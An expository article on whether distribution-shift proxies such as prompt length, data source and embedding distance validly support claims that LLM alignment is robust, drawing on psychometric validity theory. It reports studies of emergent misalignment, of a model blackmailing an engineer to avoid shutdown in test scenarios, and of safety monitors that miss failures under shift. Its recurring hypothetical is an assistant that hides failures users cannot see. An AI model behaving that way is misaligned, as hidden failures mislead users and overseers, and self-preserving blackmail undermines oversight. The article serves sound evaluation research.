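# Construct validity of distribution shift proxies in claims that alignment is robust

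## What it means to say aligned behavior holds up under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or situations a machine learning system learned from and those it receives later. Almost every system in use undergoes some shift, because no training set covers everything and the world keeps changing after training ends. Shift can cause a spam filter to miss spam. In a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt, it can also affect alignment, the match between what the model does and what its developers intended. For example, a model may refuse dangerous requests and admit its mistakes in every situation its developers tried, but behave differently in one they never thought of.

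Developers first pretrain a model, which is a very long round of training on general text. They then produce most of the intended behavior by fine-tuning the model on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as several thousand conversations in which an assistant declines to help with fraud. No such set can cover every situation in which the model will be used, so researchers want to know whether the behavior is robust. They usually test this on data that differs from the training data in some way, called out-of-distribution (OOD) data, though in practice the researcher decides what counts as different.

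### Changes in the input and changes in the right response

Let x be an input and y the right response to it. Training data follow a distribution p(x, y), which factors into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y∣x), how likely each response is to be right for that input. Either factor can change. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis, define the main types of shift by what changes and what stays fixed.

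| Type of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y∣x) | A classifier learned cats and dogs from photographs and now receives cartoons |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x∣y) | A disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | p(y∣x) | often p(x) | The usual name for a soft drink differs from one region to the next |
| Subpopulation shift | the proportions of the groups | the data within each group | A chatbot keeps the same kinds of users, with more students among them |

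With a language model, whether a shift is covariate shift or concept shift depends on how much of the situation counts as input. Suppose a hospital's assistant may read out test results to any nurse until a new privacy rule forbids it. If nobody tells the assistant about the rule, the same request now has a different right response, which is concept shift. If the hospital adds the rule to the assistant's written instructions, the input changes but the right response to each complete input does not, which is covariate shift. The size of a change in the input doesn't determine how much the right response changes. The rule may add only a dozen words to a prompt of several thousand, yet it changes the right response to the nurse's request. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) made a test set by machine-translating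 harmless conversations into Swahili, which changed nearly every word but left the conversations harmless.

No system can withstand every shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so all cats now count as dogs. The change cannot be detected from the inputs alone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes more generally that no method can be robust to arbitrary concept shift, meaning arbitrary changes in the relation between input and label. A claim of robustness is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of shifts.

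Under covariate shift, the correct response to each input stays the same, which makes the shift seem milder. If the inputs in use overlap with those in training, a statistician can correct for their different frequencies by weighting each training example by p_use(x) / p_train(x), which gives more weight to inputs that are common in use but rare in training. But if an input occurs in use and never in training, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The training data then provide no direct evidence about that input, so the model's behavior depends on how it generalizes.

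### A robustness claim in four steps

Take an invented case. A company fine-tunes a coding assistant to tell users plainly when it has failed at a task, and then announces that the assistant's honesty is robust out of distribution. The reasoning behind such an announcement runs as follows:

1. Train the model on data from a training distribution, P.
2. Choose test data from a test distribution, Q, that differs from P in some observable respect, such as length. That observable respect is the shift proxy.
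3. Measure the behavior on Q.
4. Conclude that the behavior will hold in real use, whose distribution is the target distribution, D.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that steers a language model's output during generation. The researchers trained the method on SHP, a collection of general Reddit-style prompts, and tested it on HH-RLHF and on HarmfulQA, a collection of malicious prompts. It beat the alternatives on both, and they take this to suggest that it is "robust to shifts in the input distribution". The results show only that the method did better than those alternatives on two other sets of prompts. Any broader claim of robustness assumes that the shift from SHP to those sets resembles the shifts a deployed system will encounter.

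Let r(x) be the probability that the model misbehaves on input x. The test estimates R(Q), the average of r(x) over the test distribution Q, while the robustness claim concerns R(D), the average over the distribution D of inputs in real use. If no input is more than c times as common in D as in Q, then R(D) is at most c × R(Q). For example, with a misbehavior rate of 0.1% on the test and c = 20, the rate in use is at most 2%. If D includes a situation that Q lacks, no finite c exists, and the test gives no upper bound on the misbehavior rate in that situation. A shift proxy such as length measures how Q differs from the training distribution P, so it can't establish c, which depends on how D differs from Q.

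Researchers assume that inputs fall into kinds and that a model behaves similarly within each kind, so a few hundred test prompts can represent millions of real ones even if the exact prompts never recur. The choice of proxy determines what these kinds are, usually without any argument for them. The inference from Q to D depends on that choice. For example, a test on long prompts supports a claim about other situations only if length, or something correlated with it, changes how the model behaves.

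P can also be unclear, because companies seldom publish everything they trained a model on. An outsider therefore often cannot tell whether a test set lies outside P. Feng and colleagues addressed this by training their own monitors on a restricted dataset that excluded the failures they meant to test. The underlying models' pretraining data may still have included such failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters less, because models learn which behaviors are acceptable mainly from the training that follows.

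Reports from two developers in 2026 show how much such claims depend on the choice of test distribution Q. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), studied fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own can cause harm, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. One good version of training on scenarios built to resemble the test cut the measured rate of misbehavior from 22% to about 3%, but this kind of direct training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. They then trained on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This matched the best test result with 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 85 million, and it did better on a broader assessment. They conclude that alignment training can generalize out of distribution.

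OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less hopeful result for a related technique, midtraining, which adds a stage between pretraining and later training. One version of the model was midtrained on documents about AI systems that choose the aligned action, and another on documents about systems that choose the misaligned one. The researchers ordered their tests by presumed distance from those documents. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the two versions differed as expected. On chat tests they mostly scored alike, and on tests where the model acts as an agent, neither differed on average from a model that had skipped midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also found that generalization was inconsistent, and that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override the effects of midtraining.

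These findings do not contradict one another, since the documents, the models and the later training all differed. They are also hard to compare, because in both the Anthropic and OpenAI reports, researchers used their own judgment to decide how far the tests were from training. There is no common scale for telling whether the tests that Anthropic's models passed were further from training than those on which OpenAI's effect vanished. The ranking of methods may also change with distance from the training distribution. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on different ethical perspectives can rank differently in distribution and further from it.

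Even the careful reports do not establish the last step, to D. Kutasov and colleagues write that they cannot rule out harmful autonomous action in scenarios their evaluations miss. In another 2026 report, researchers at Anthropic say that a simulated audit's relevance depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves the same way inside and outside the audit.

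### Behavior, reward models and monitors

Researchers use the word "robust" to describe a trained model's behavior, the reward model used to train it, and the monitor used to oversee it. A result about the robustness of one does not establish whether the others are robust.

Different tests of a model's behavior can lead to conflicting conclusions about whether it is still aligned. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. They use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.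 Yet models fine-tuned this way typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a researcher who tested only refusals would have reported that alignment had held.

A reward model scores responses as a substitute for human approval. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. A reward model's robustness can depend on the kind of shift. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which output a score directly, with implicit ones, which derive it from the probabilities a language model assigns to the response. On in-distribution mathematics data, the two were almost equally accurate, at 0.979 and 0.972. When only the wording shifted, the explicit kind's accuracy was 0.918, while the implicit kind's was close to chance at 0.515. When the subject shifted, both were close to chance,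 at 0.563 and 0.517.

A good reward model does not guarantee a good policy, which is the model trained on the reward model's scores. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models and found that benchmark accuracy correlated strongly (0.87) with success at picking the best of 16 responses. When they used 17 reward models for training, high scorers often failed to improve the policy if it came from a different base model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports the Spearman correlation between how reward models rank on a benchmark and how they rank in use, for example by the quality of the models they train. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means the order is reversed. Across three benchmarks and two uses, the correlation ranged from about 0.03 to 0.37.

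Monitors flag conversations that look unsafe. Some are language models, and others are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

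A monitor of either kind typically outputs a score and raises an alarm above some threshold, so it can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, so a monitor that flags 3 of 100 innocent coding questions has a rate of 3%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses, such as 20% if it misses 20 of 100 attacks. Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. One monitor then missed 9.2% of unsafe conversations of the kind in its training data and an average of 61.2% across seven new kinds. Its miss rates on the new kinds ranged from 17.3% for responses that try to control the user to 100% for insecure code.

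Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Because the AUROC ignores the threshold, it can miss failures under distribution shift. If every score rises by the same amount on long conversations, the AUROC among long conversations stays the same, but a threshold set on short ones starts to flag many harmless users.

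A monitor can also remain accurate under a distribution shift that causes aligned behavior to fail. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A probe for harmfulness might therefore still detect harmful requests that the model has stopped refusing.

### Length, source and distance

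The company with the honest coding assistant still has to choose its Q, and the three most common proxies in practice are length, source and distance in an embedding space. For length, it could test on conversations ten times as long as those in training. For source, it could take prompts from a different dataset, topic or format, as researchers at Anthropic did in a 2026 experiment that fine-tuned models on preferences about cheese and then measured their preferences over unseen items and their political opinions in other domains, such as art and transportation. For distance, it could test on the prompts furthest from the training data in the embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts lie close together, so "reset my password" is near "I forgot my login" and far from a soup recipe.

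Suppose the assistant passes all three tests, but in every training conversation the failure produced an error message on the user's screen. Training would then have rewarded the rule "report every failure" and the rule "report only failures the user can see" equally. If the long, foreign and distant test prompts also put their errors on the screen, an assistant that learned the second rule would still pass. But if something fails while it runs unattended overnight, it may report in the morning that everything worked. The conversation that exposes this could be short, come from the company's own users and be close to the training data.

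For the test to support the claim, Q must contain situations in which an assistant with the wrong rule acts differently from one with the right rule. Those situations must match the ones that arise in D closely enough for the result to carry over. The score must also reflect honesty rather than, say, the difficulty of keeping track of a long conversation. Length, source and distance may or may not correlate with these conditions, and a researcher can find out only by checking. Few researchers do. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) observe in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that earlier evaluations of language models assumed the shift and did not measure it. Psychologists have long had to justify their proxies in the same way, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly either.

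## How psychologists test whether a measure captures its concept

Psychologists use the word construct for a concept that they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as hunger. A researcher can record the hours since an animal last ate, and this number is usually higher for hungrier animals. But if hunger means that the body needs food, an animal that has run all day is hungrier than one that has slept, even if both last ate at the same time. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use hours since feeding to explain why a convenient measurement cannot simply replace the construct. Prompt length is a similar proxy for distribution shift. It is easy to measure and may often accompany the shift a researcher cares about, but two prompts of equal length can put a model in very different situations.

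Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the claim that a measure captures its construct. The term came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. The committee also recognized three simpler kinds of validity. A test has predictive validity if it predicts a later outcome, such as job performance, and concurrent validity if it agrees with an accepted measure taken at the same time. It has content validity if its items are a fair sample of a defined domain, such as the words on a school's spelling list. All three require an outcome or a domain that researchers already accept, and construct validation is for cases where they have neither. A company needs a shift proxy because it has to claim that its assistant's alignment is robust before it can observe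 the assistant's future conversations and count the failures.

### A theory that ties the measure to other observations

According to Cronbach and Meehl, explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs to each other, and others connect constructs to observable things. The network must include some laws that involve observable things, or nobody could test it.

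Suppose a questionnaire correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition. These two readings predict different correlations with other measures. If the questionnaire also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness, but hardly at all with the students' vocational aims, the results fit the anxiety reading and make the ambition reading unlikely.

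A network for distribution shift could start with equally modest laws. The rule a model learns in training can match the rule its developers intended on every training input and differ from it elsewhere. One law might be that a shift causes misbehavior when it introduces situations where the two rules differ. Another might be that rewording has little effect if the situation stays the same. Suppose a coding assistant has learned to report only visible failures. Under these laws, a good measure of shift should give a high value to a failure during an unattended overnight run, and a low value to the harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues translated into Swahili. A measure that counts unfamiliar words would probably do the opposite.

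Researchers cannot settle whether a measure is valid unless they share a network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it doesn't. The same disagreement would arise over the Swahili test set if one researcher counted any new vocabulary as shift and another counted only new situations. Even with an agreed network, researchers cannot tell from a failed prediction whether the measure or the theory is at fault, though a measure that keeps failing can eventually no longer be considered valid.

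Validity also comes in degrees, and correlations can sometimes put bounds on it. If creativity is defined as having nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%. The same arithmetic could be applied to an embedding distance that correlates with prompt difficulty, provided that difficulty is not part of the definition of shift.

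Cronbach and Meehl do not require a measure to be well understood at the start. People first trusted the thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It then proved more regular than touch, and physicists eventually explained why. People now trust a thermometer over touch when they disagree. Researchers' sense of how far a test lies from training, which OpenAI used to order its midtraining tests, could be a similar starting point for a measure of shift. A proxy that improved on this ordering would predict failures the ordering misses, rather than merely reproduce it.

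Another check is whether coaching that raises a pupil's test score also improves the pupil's schoolwork. If it does, the test has responded to something real; if not, the test is a poor measure of the ability. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on scenarios like those in their test, and its score improved but its behavior on separate audits did not. After such training, a good score on that test is weak evidence about behavior elsewhere.

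### Agreement across methods

Two measures can agree because they capture the same construct or because they use similar methods. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes a way to distinguish these explanations. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should correlate strongly across methods, which is convergent evidence, and more strongly than measures of different traits, which is discriminant evidence.

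One example uses data from a study by Burwen and Campbell, who measured people's attitudes toward their father, their boss and their peers, using both an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits for each. The bold numbers in the table are correlations between the two measures of the same attitude. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is.

| | Father, interview | Boss, interview | Peers, interview | Father, checklist | Boss, checklist | Peers, checklist |
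|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father, interview | – | | | | | |
| Boss, interview | 0.64 | – | | | | |
| Peers, interview | 0.65 | 0.76 | – | | | |
| Father, checklist | **0.40** | 0.08 | 0.09 | (0.24) | | |
| Boss, checklist | 0.19 | **−0.10** | −0.03 | 0.23 | (0.34) | |
| Peers, checklist | 0.27 | 0.11 | **0.23** | 0.21 | 0.45 | (0.55) |

Campbell and Fiske read such a matrix against four requirements:

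1. The bold values should be clearly above zero. The value for fathers is 0.40 and the value for peers is 0.23, but the value for bosses is −0.10, so the two methods do not agree at all about attitudes toward bosses.
2. Each bold value should exceed the correlations in its row and column that share neither attitude nor method. For fathers these are 0.08, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.27, all below 0.40. For peers, 0.23 beats three of the four but not 0.27.
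3. Each bold value should exceed the correlations between different attitudes measured by the same method. For fathers, 0.40 is higher than the checklist's 0.23 and 0.21 but well below the interview's 0.64 and 0.65. A person's answer about their father in the interview therefore reveals more about their other interview answers than about their father on the checklist.
4. The pattern among attitudes should be the same throughout. Within each method, bosses and peers have the highest correlation (0.76 and 0.45). Across methods they have the lowest (0.11 and −0.03).

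The full matrix contains no evidence of a general attitude toward authority, but a researcher who had used only interviews would have seen a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes toward fathers and toward bosses, and might have concluded that there was one.

Robustness researchers could make the same mistake. Suppose a researcher scores many test sets for the novelty of their situations and the difficulty of their tasks, once with an embedding-based formula and once with human raters. If the formula's novelty and difficulty scores correlate 0.7, but its novelty scores correlate only 0.2 with the human novelty ratings, the formula mostly reflects properties of the embedding. Adding a second embedding from a similar model would not help much, because Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability and only agreement between very different methods as validity.

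A supposed construct can also turn out to be an old one under a new name. In a 1936 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyze, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than they correlated with subtests of mental alertness. The data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. A shift proxy would fail in the same way if it did not help predict a model's errors once researchers accounted for question difficulty.

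### Leaving things out and letting things in

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, sorts the threats to construct validity into two groups. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick holds that both affect every assessment, so researchers validating a measure should examine how much of each is present.

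A test made only of long conversations underrepresents distribution shift if it leaves out failures that the user cannot see, unattended work and conflicting instructions. Adding more conversations of the same type does not fix this.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a history or science test with such demanding prose that poor readers fail despite knowing the subject. Similarly, a coding assistant may give a false report at the end of a very long conversation because it has lost track of which command failed, which makes it look less honest than it is. Irrelevant easiness comes from clues that let someone respond correctly without the ability being tested, or from material they already know. If every unusual test prompt contains a phrase that appeared next to refusals in the model's training data, the model may refuse because of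 the phrase, and the test will overstate the model's robustness. Messick adds that realistic simulations are especially prone to this problem, because people manage a complex context by using the clues in it.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. An assistant that loses track of a long conversation can give false reports without being dishonest, so a test of honesty in general should exclude those errors. If the claim is that users can rely on the assistant's reports in long sessions, the test should include them, because a false report does the user the same harm whether the assistant was dishonest or lost track.

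Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) gives researchers a way to make such dependence explicit. Kane treats validation as an argument. The researcher first writes down every inference that leads from the observed performance to the final conclusion, and then looks for the weakest one. For the company with the coding assistant, the argument could look like this:

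| Inference | From | To | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | the assistant's replies | a misbehavior rate on the test prompts | the grader recognizes a dishonest report |
| Generalization | the rate on those prompts | the rate across the whole test distribution, Q | the prompts are a fair sample of Q |
| Extrapolation | the rate on Q | the rate in real use, D | Q includes the situations in D where the learned rule could fail |
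| Decision | the rate in D | a release without further safeguards | the remaining failures are tolerable |

Evidence for one inference does not support the next. A larger sample of long prompts gives a more precise estimate of the rate on Q, but it does not make Q more like D. Under this approach, a company that claims only that its model is honest in long coding sessions needs much less support for its extrapolation than one that claims robustness out of distribution.

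### What the word "valid" applies to

Psychologists disagree about whether validity belongs to a test or to the way people interpret its scores. Messick takes the second view. In his unified theory of validity, a test's content, its predictions, its correlations with other measures and even the social consequences of using it are all evidence about whether an interpretation of the scores is justified. The same test can support one interpretation and not another, and an interpretation can become more or less valid as evidence comes in.

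Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject this view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), holding that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. By their definition, a mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. It would be valid even if nobody had gathered evidence of this, and a test that lacked such a causal link would be invalid however strong its correlations were.

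Prompt length does not fit the causal condition well, because the shift that matters does not determine how many tokens a prompt contains. If the two are connected, the causation usually runs the other way, since a researcher lengthens the prompt and this may create an unfamiliar situation. On the causal view, length is therefore a poor measure of shift, though it may be a useful way to produce it. Embedding distance comes closer to meeting the condition, since a new situation changes the text and the text determines the embedding. But a new language or writing style also changes the embedding.

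The existence condition is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the amount of shift that matters depends on the model as well as the data. Two coding assistants could learn different habits from the same training data, one reporting every failure and the other reporting only visible ones. A shift to unattended overnight work would be dangerous only for the second. Any distance computed from the texts alone is the same for both assistants, so it cannot vary with the amount of shift that matters. It could at best estimate the risk for models of a certain type.

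The unified view would let a researcher use such a distance if evidence supported their interpretation of it. The researcher would have to state whether a high value means that more failures are likely, that someone should inspect the inputs by hand, or something else. They would also have to defend that interpretation against alternatives, such as that the distance measures difficulty. Messick would also ask about the consequences of using the measure. For example, if developers compete to pass long-prompt tests, they may improve their models' memory for long texts and neglect how well the models work unattended.

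The two views recommend much of the same research. Someone who wants to show that an attribute causes a measurement will try to change the attribute and see whether the measurement changes too. Messick also thinks the effects of experimental manipulations are probably more informative than the correlations psychologists have mostly relied on. The views differ more over what to conclude when nobody has done such experiments. For Borsboom and colleagues, an untested proxy may already be valid or invalid without researchers knowing which, whereas on the unified view researchers do not yet have a justified interpretation of it.

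### A test split as an experimental treatment

In a typical psychological test, many people answer the same questions, and researchers interpret differences in score as differences between people. A robustness test usually keeps the model fixed and changes the inputs. It measures R(Q) − R(P), the misbehavior rate on the shifted inputs minus the rate on new inputs from the training distribution. The test is therefore structured like an experiment, with the choice of inputs as the treatment and misbehavior as the outcome. "Out of distribution" is the researcher's label for the treatment, and it may not describe the inputs correctly.

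Shadish, Cook and Campbell's textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002) applies construct validity to treatments as well as to outcomes, people and settings. It distinguishes this from internal validity, which concerns whether the treatment caused the observed change. For example, patients who receive a new talking therapy in a trial might recover faster than patients on a waiting list. If the researchers assigned patients at random, they can be fairly sure that the therapy sessions helped. But the sessions also gave patients an hour of sympathetic attention every week, and that attention alone may have sped up their recovery. If so, the researchers would be wrong to attribute this real effect to the therapy's specific techniques.

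Tests of language models have strong internal validity. A researcher can give the same frozen model both sets of inputs in fresh conversations, so memory of the first set can't affect its responses to the second. Apart from chance variation, a difference in behavior must come from the inputs. Construct validity is much less secure. A set of long conversations from a new source may also have different topics, less patient users and harder tasks, and R(Q) − R(P) combines the effects of all of these. Shadish, Cook and Campbell warn against relying on a single version of a treatment, as a test on one additional dataset does, because researchers then cannot separate that version's peculiarities from the construct.

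The problem is worse when the test finds no difference, and a claim of robustness is a claim that there is no difference worth worrying about. If a model behaves equally well on short and long conversations, the researcher should check that the long ones put it in a new situation, just as someone should check that the pills contained the drug when a drug trial finds no benefit.

A manipulation check tests whether an experimental condition changed what it was meant to change and nothing else important. A psychologist who tries to make one of two groups of students anxious by announcing an exam might ask both groups how anxious they feel and whether they understood the instructions. If the groups report equal anxiety, the psychologist can't learn anything about anxiety from finding no difference in the main experiment. If only one group misunderstood the instructions, that confusion may explain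 a difference instead of anxiety. For a shift proxy, one relevant check is whether the task also became harder for a comparison model trained on the shifted data.

Such checks require some measure of whether the situation is new. A single proxy can serve as both a score and a treatment. When a researcher uses embedding distance to rank prompts, the distance is a score, and the questions of Campbell and Fiske apply. When the researcher puts the most distant tenth of the prompts into a test set, membership in that set is a treatment. The distance could rank prompts sensibly and still produce a confounded test set, for example if the most distant prompts were mostly garbled text.

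### How machine learning has adopted these ideas

Language model researchers have begun to examine the construct validity of their benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the results and justified its claims.

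Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often had this problem with concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had constructed for the purpose. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

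The review also found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The numbers in the exam are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Using another exam of the same type as the out-of-distribution test would not reveal this weakness.

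These figures describe benchmarks in general, and the review did not examine shift proxies specifically. It also left out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, which include many safety evaluations. The coding required judgment, and when two reviewers separately assessed 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The findings are still unfavorable to robustness claims, because a test of robust alignment is subject to any weakness in how researchers measure alignment, as well as to the problem of measuring shift.

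Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for people who design benchmarks. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start instead from the claim that a test result is meant to support. They distinguish a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fairly strong evidence that a model can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, which is a criterion. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which is a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what was tested, the more evidence it needs. A test that gives weak support for a broad claim may therefore still be a good test of a narrower one.

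By this standard, "the assistant reported 98% of failures in a sample of conversations of over 50,000 tokens" is a criterion claim. It needs a representative sample and, if the company wants to apply the result in another setting, evidence that it carries over. "The assistant's honesty is robust" is a claim about a construct, so it also needs convergent and discriminant evidence.

Salaudeen and colleagues, unlike Messick, do not treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity. They allow that a measurement may be useful because it predicts an outcome, even if nobody can say what construct it reflects. If pass rates on long prompts reliably predicted incident rates after release, a company could use them without any theory of shift. But the company would have to estimate the relation from past models and uses, and it might not hold for new ones. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar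 point about school counselors, who must often predict behavior in situations for which nobody has computed a correlation. There may also be too few serious alignment failures to estimate the relation.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to measure construct validity with factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer a few hidden abilities from many test scores. Factor analysis assumes x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its hidden capabilities and e is error. The entries of L, called loadings, measure how strongly each score depends on each capability. If two benchmarks measure the same capability, both should have high loadings on it, while an unrelated benchmark should have a low one.

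Kearns applied this to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar factor as a general ability, but Kearns found that it rose with the number of parameters in the model and regards it as largely a stand-in for size. Kearns's own version includes size and replaces the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. This more even division seems to result mostly from the curve, since a version with the curve but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%.

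Kearns also used the inferred capabilities to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the best existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one of the 19 tasks accounted for about 70% of it. So the study does not yet show that capabilities inferred this way predict performance on new tasks better than simpler summaries do. Its result about model size is more useful for research on distribution shift. If larger models do better on every out-of-distribution test, the tests will correlate strongly with each other, and a researcher could mistake this for convergent evidence that they all measure robustness to the same shift.

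### Methods made for people

These methods may not suit language models, because psychologists developed them for people, whose traits are fairly stable and who belong to a definable population. A change of instructions can turn a polite assistant into a rude one. Kearns also points out that the available models are not really a sample from a population. Companies may release only those that test well, new models quickly replace old ones, and size affects nearly every score in a way that has no human equivalent. Many public models are also slight variations on one another. In an earlier factor analysis that Kearns discusses, Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove such near-duplicates.

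The objection applies to methods that depend on correlations across models. Thousands of related models provide much less information than thousands of unrelated people would, and a factor found among last year's models may not exist among this year's. The objection applies less to the logic of validation. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate their argument with temperature, which is not a human trait, and say that whether scores should be stable depends on the theory of the construct. If the theory is that a model's honesty depends on whether the user can see a failure, then scores that change with visibility support it. Messick's account of validity explicitly includes scores that describe situations and environments, such as how stressful a situation is. Distribution shift is more like the stressfulness of a situation than a personality trait, because it concerns the relation between a situation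 and what the model learned before.

AI researchers can also run experiments that psychologists cannot. They can copy a model exactly, give each copy a different version of the same situation, and train new models whose learned rules they know in advance. They can therefore test a shift proxy by changing one thing at a time, and seldom need to rely on correlations across existing models. These experiments still need a theory of which changes should affect behavior. Salaudeen and colleagues say that current evaluation lacks an explicit nomological network for AI constructs. Researchers can learn from psychology how to build and test such a network, but its laws have to come from evidence about how training shapes a model's behavior.

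## Which shifts matter for aligned behavior

Call the behavior that developers want the intended rule, g, and the behavior that training produced the learned rule, f. Each maps a situation to a response. Where several responses would be acceptable, f ≠ g means that the model's response is not one of them. The harm of moving from the training distribution P to another distribution Q is then

Pr_Q[f ≠ g] − Pr_P[f ≠ g],

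which is the earlier R(Q) − R(P), the difference in misbehavior rates, with any departure from the intended rule counted as misbehavior.

Suppose that situations fall into kinds, that kind k has share P_k before the shift and Q_k after it, and that the model departs from the intended rule at a rate r_k in that kind. The harm from the shift is the sum of (Q_k − P_k) × r_k over all kinds. If r_k is zero, kind k contributes nothing, no matter how common it becomes or how strange its text looks. The shift causes harm only when situations with a high r_k become more common. The formula counts all departures equally, but a developer who worries more about sabotage than rudeness could weight each r_k by severity.

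The coding assistant that learned to report only the failures a user can see was trained on 1,000 conversations. A step fails in 200 of them, and all 200 display an error message, so f and g agree throughout. A researcher makes two test sets from these conversations. For the first, the researcher translates them into Swahili, a language the assistant knows well, and pads them with small talk to ten times their length. For the second, the researcher adds one sentence to each original conversation: "Run this overnight and I'll read your summary tomorrow." In this set, the error message for 150 of the 200 failures now goes to a log file that the user never opens.

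| | Training data | Translated and padded | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | – | nearly all | nine per conversation |
| Failed steps | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Failures the user cannot see | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Pr[f ≠ g] | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Harm | – | 0 points | 15 points |

Length and vocabulary would both rank the translated set as the larger shift, but only the overnight set does any harm.

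### What a distance can guarantee

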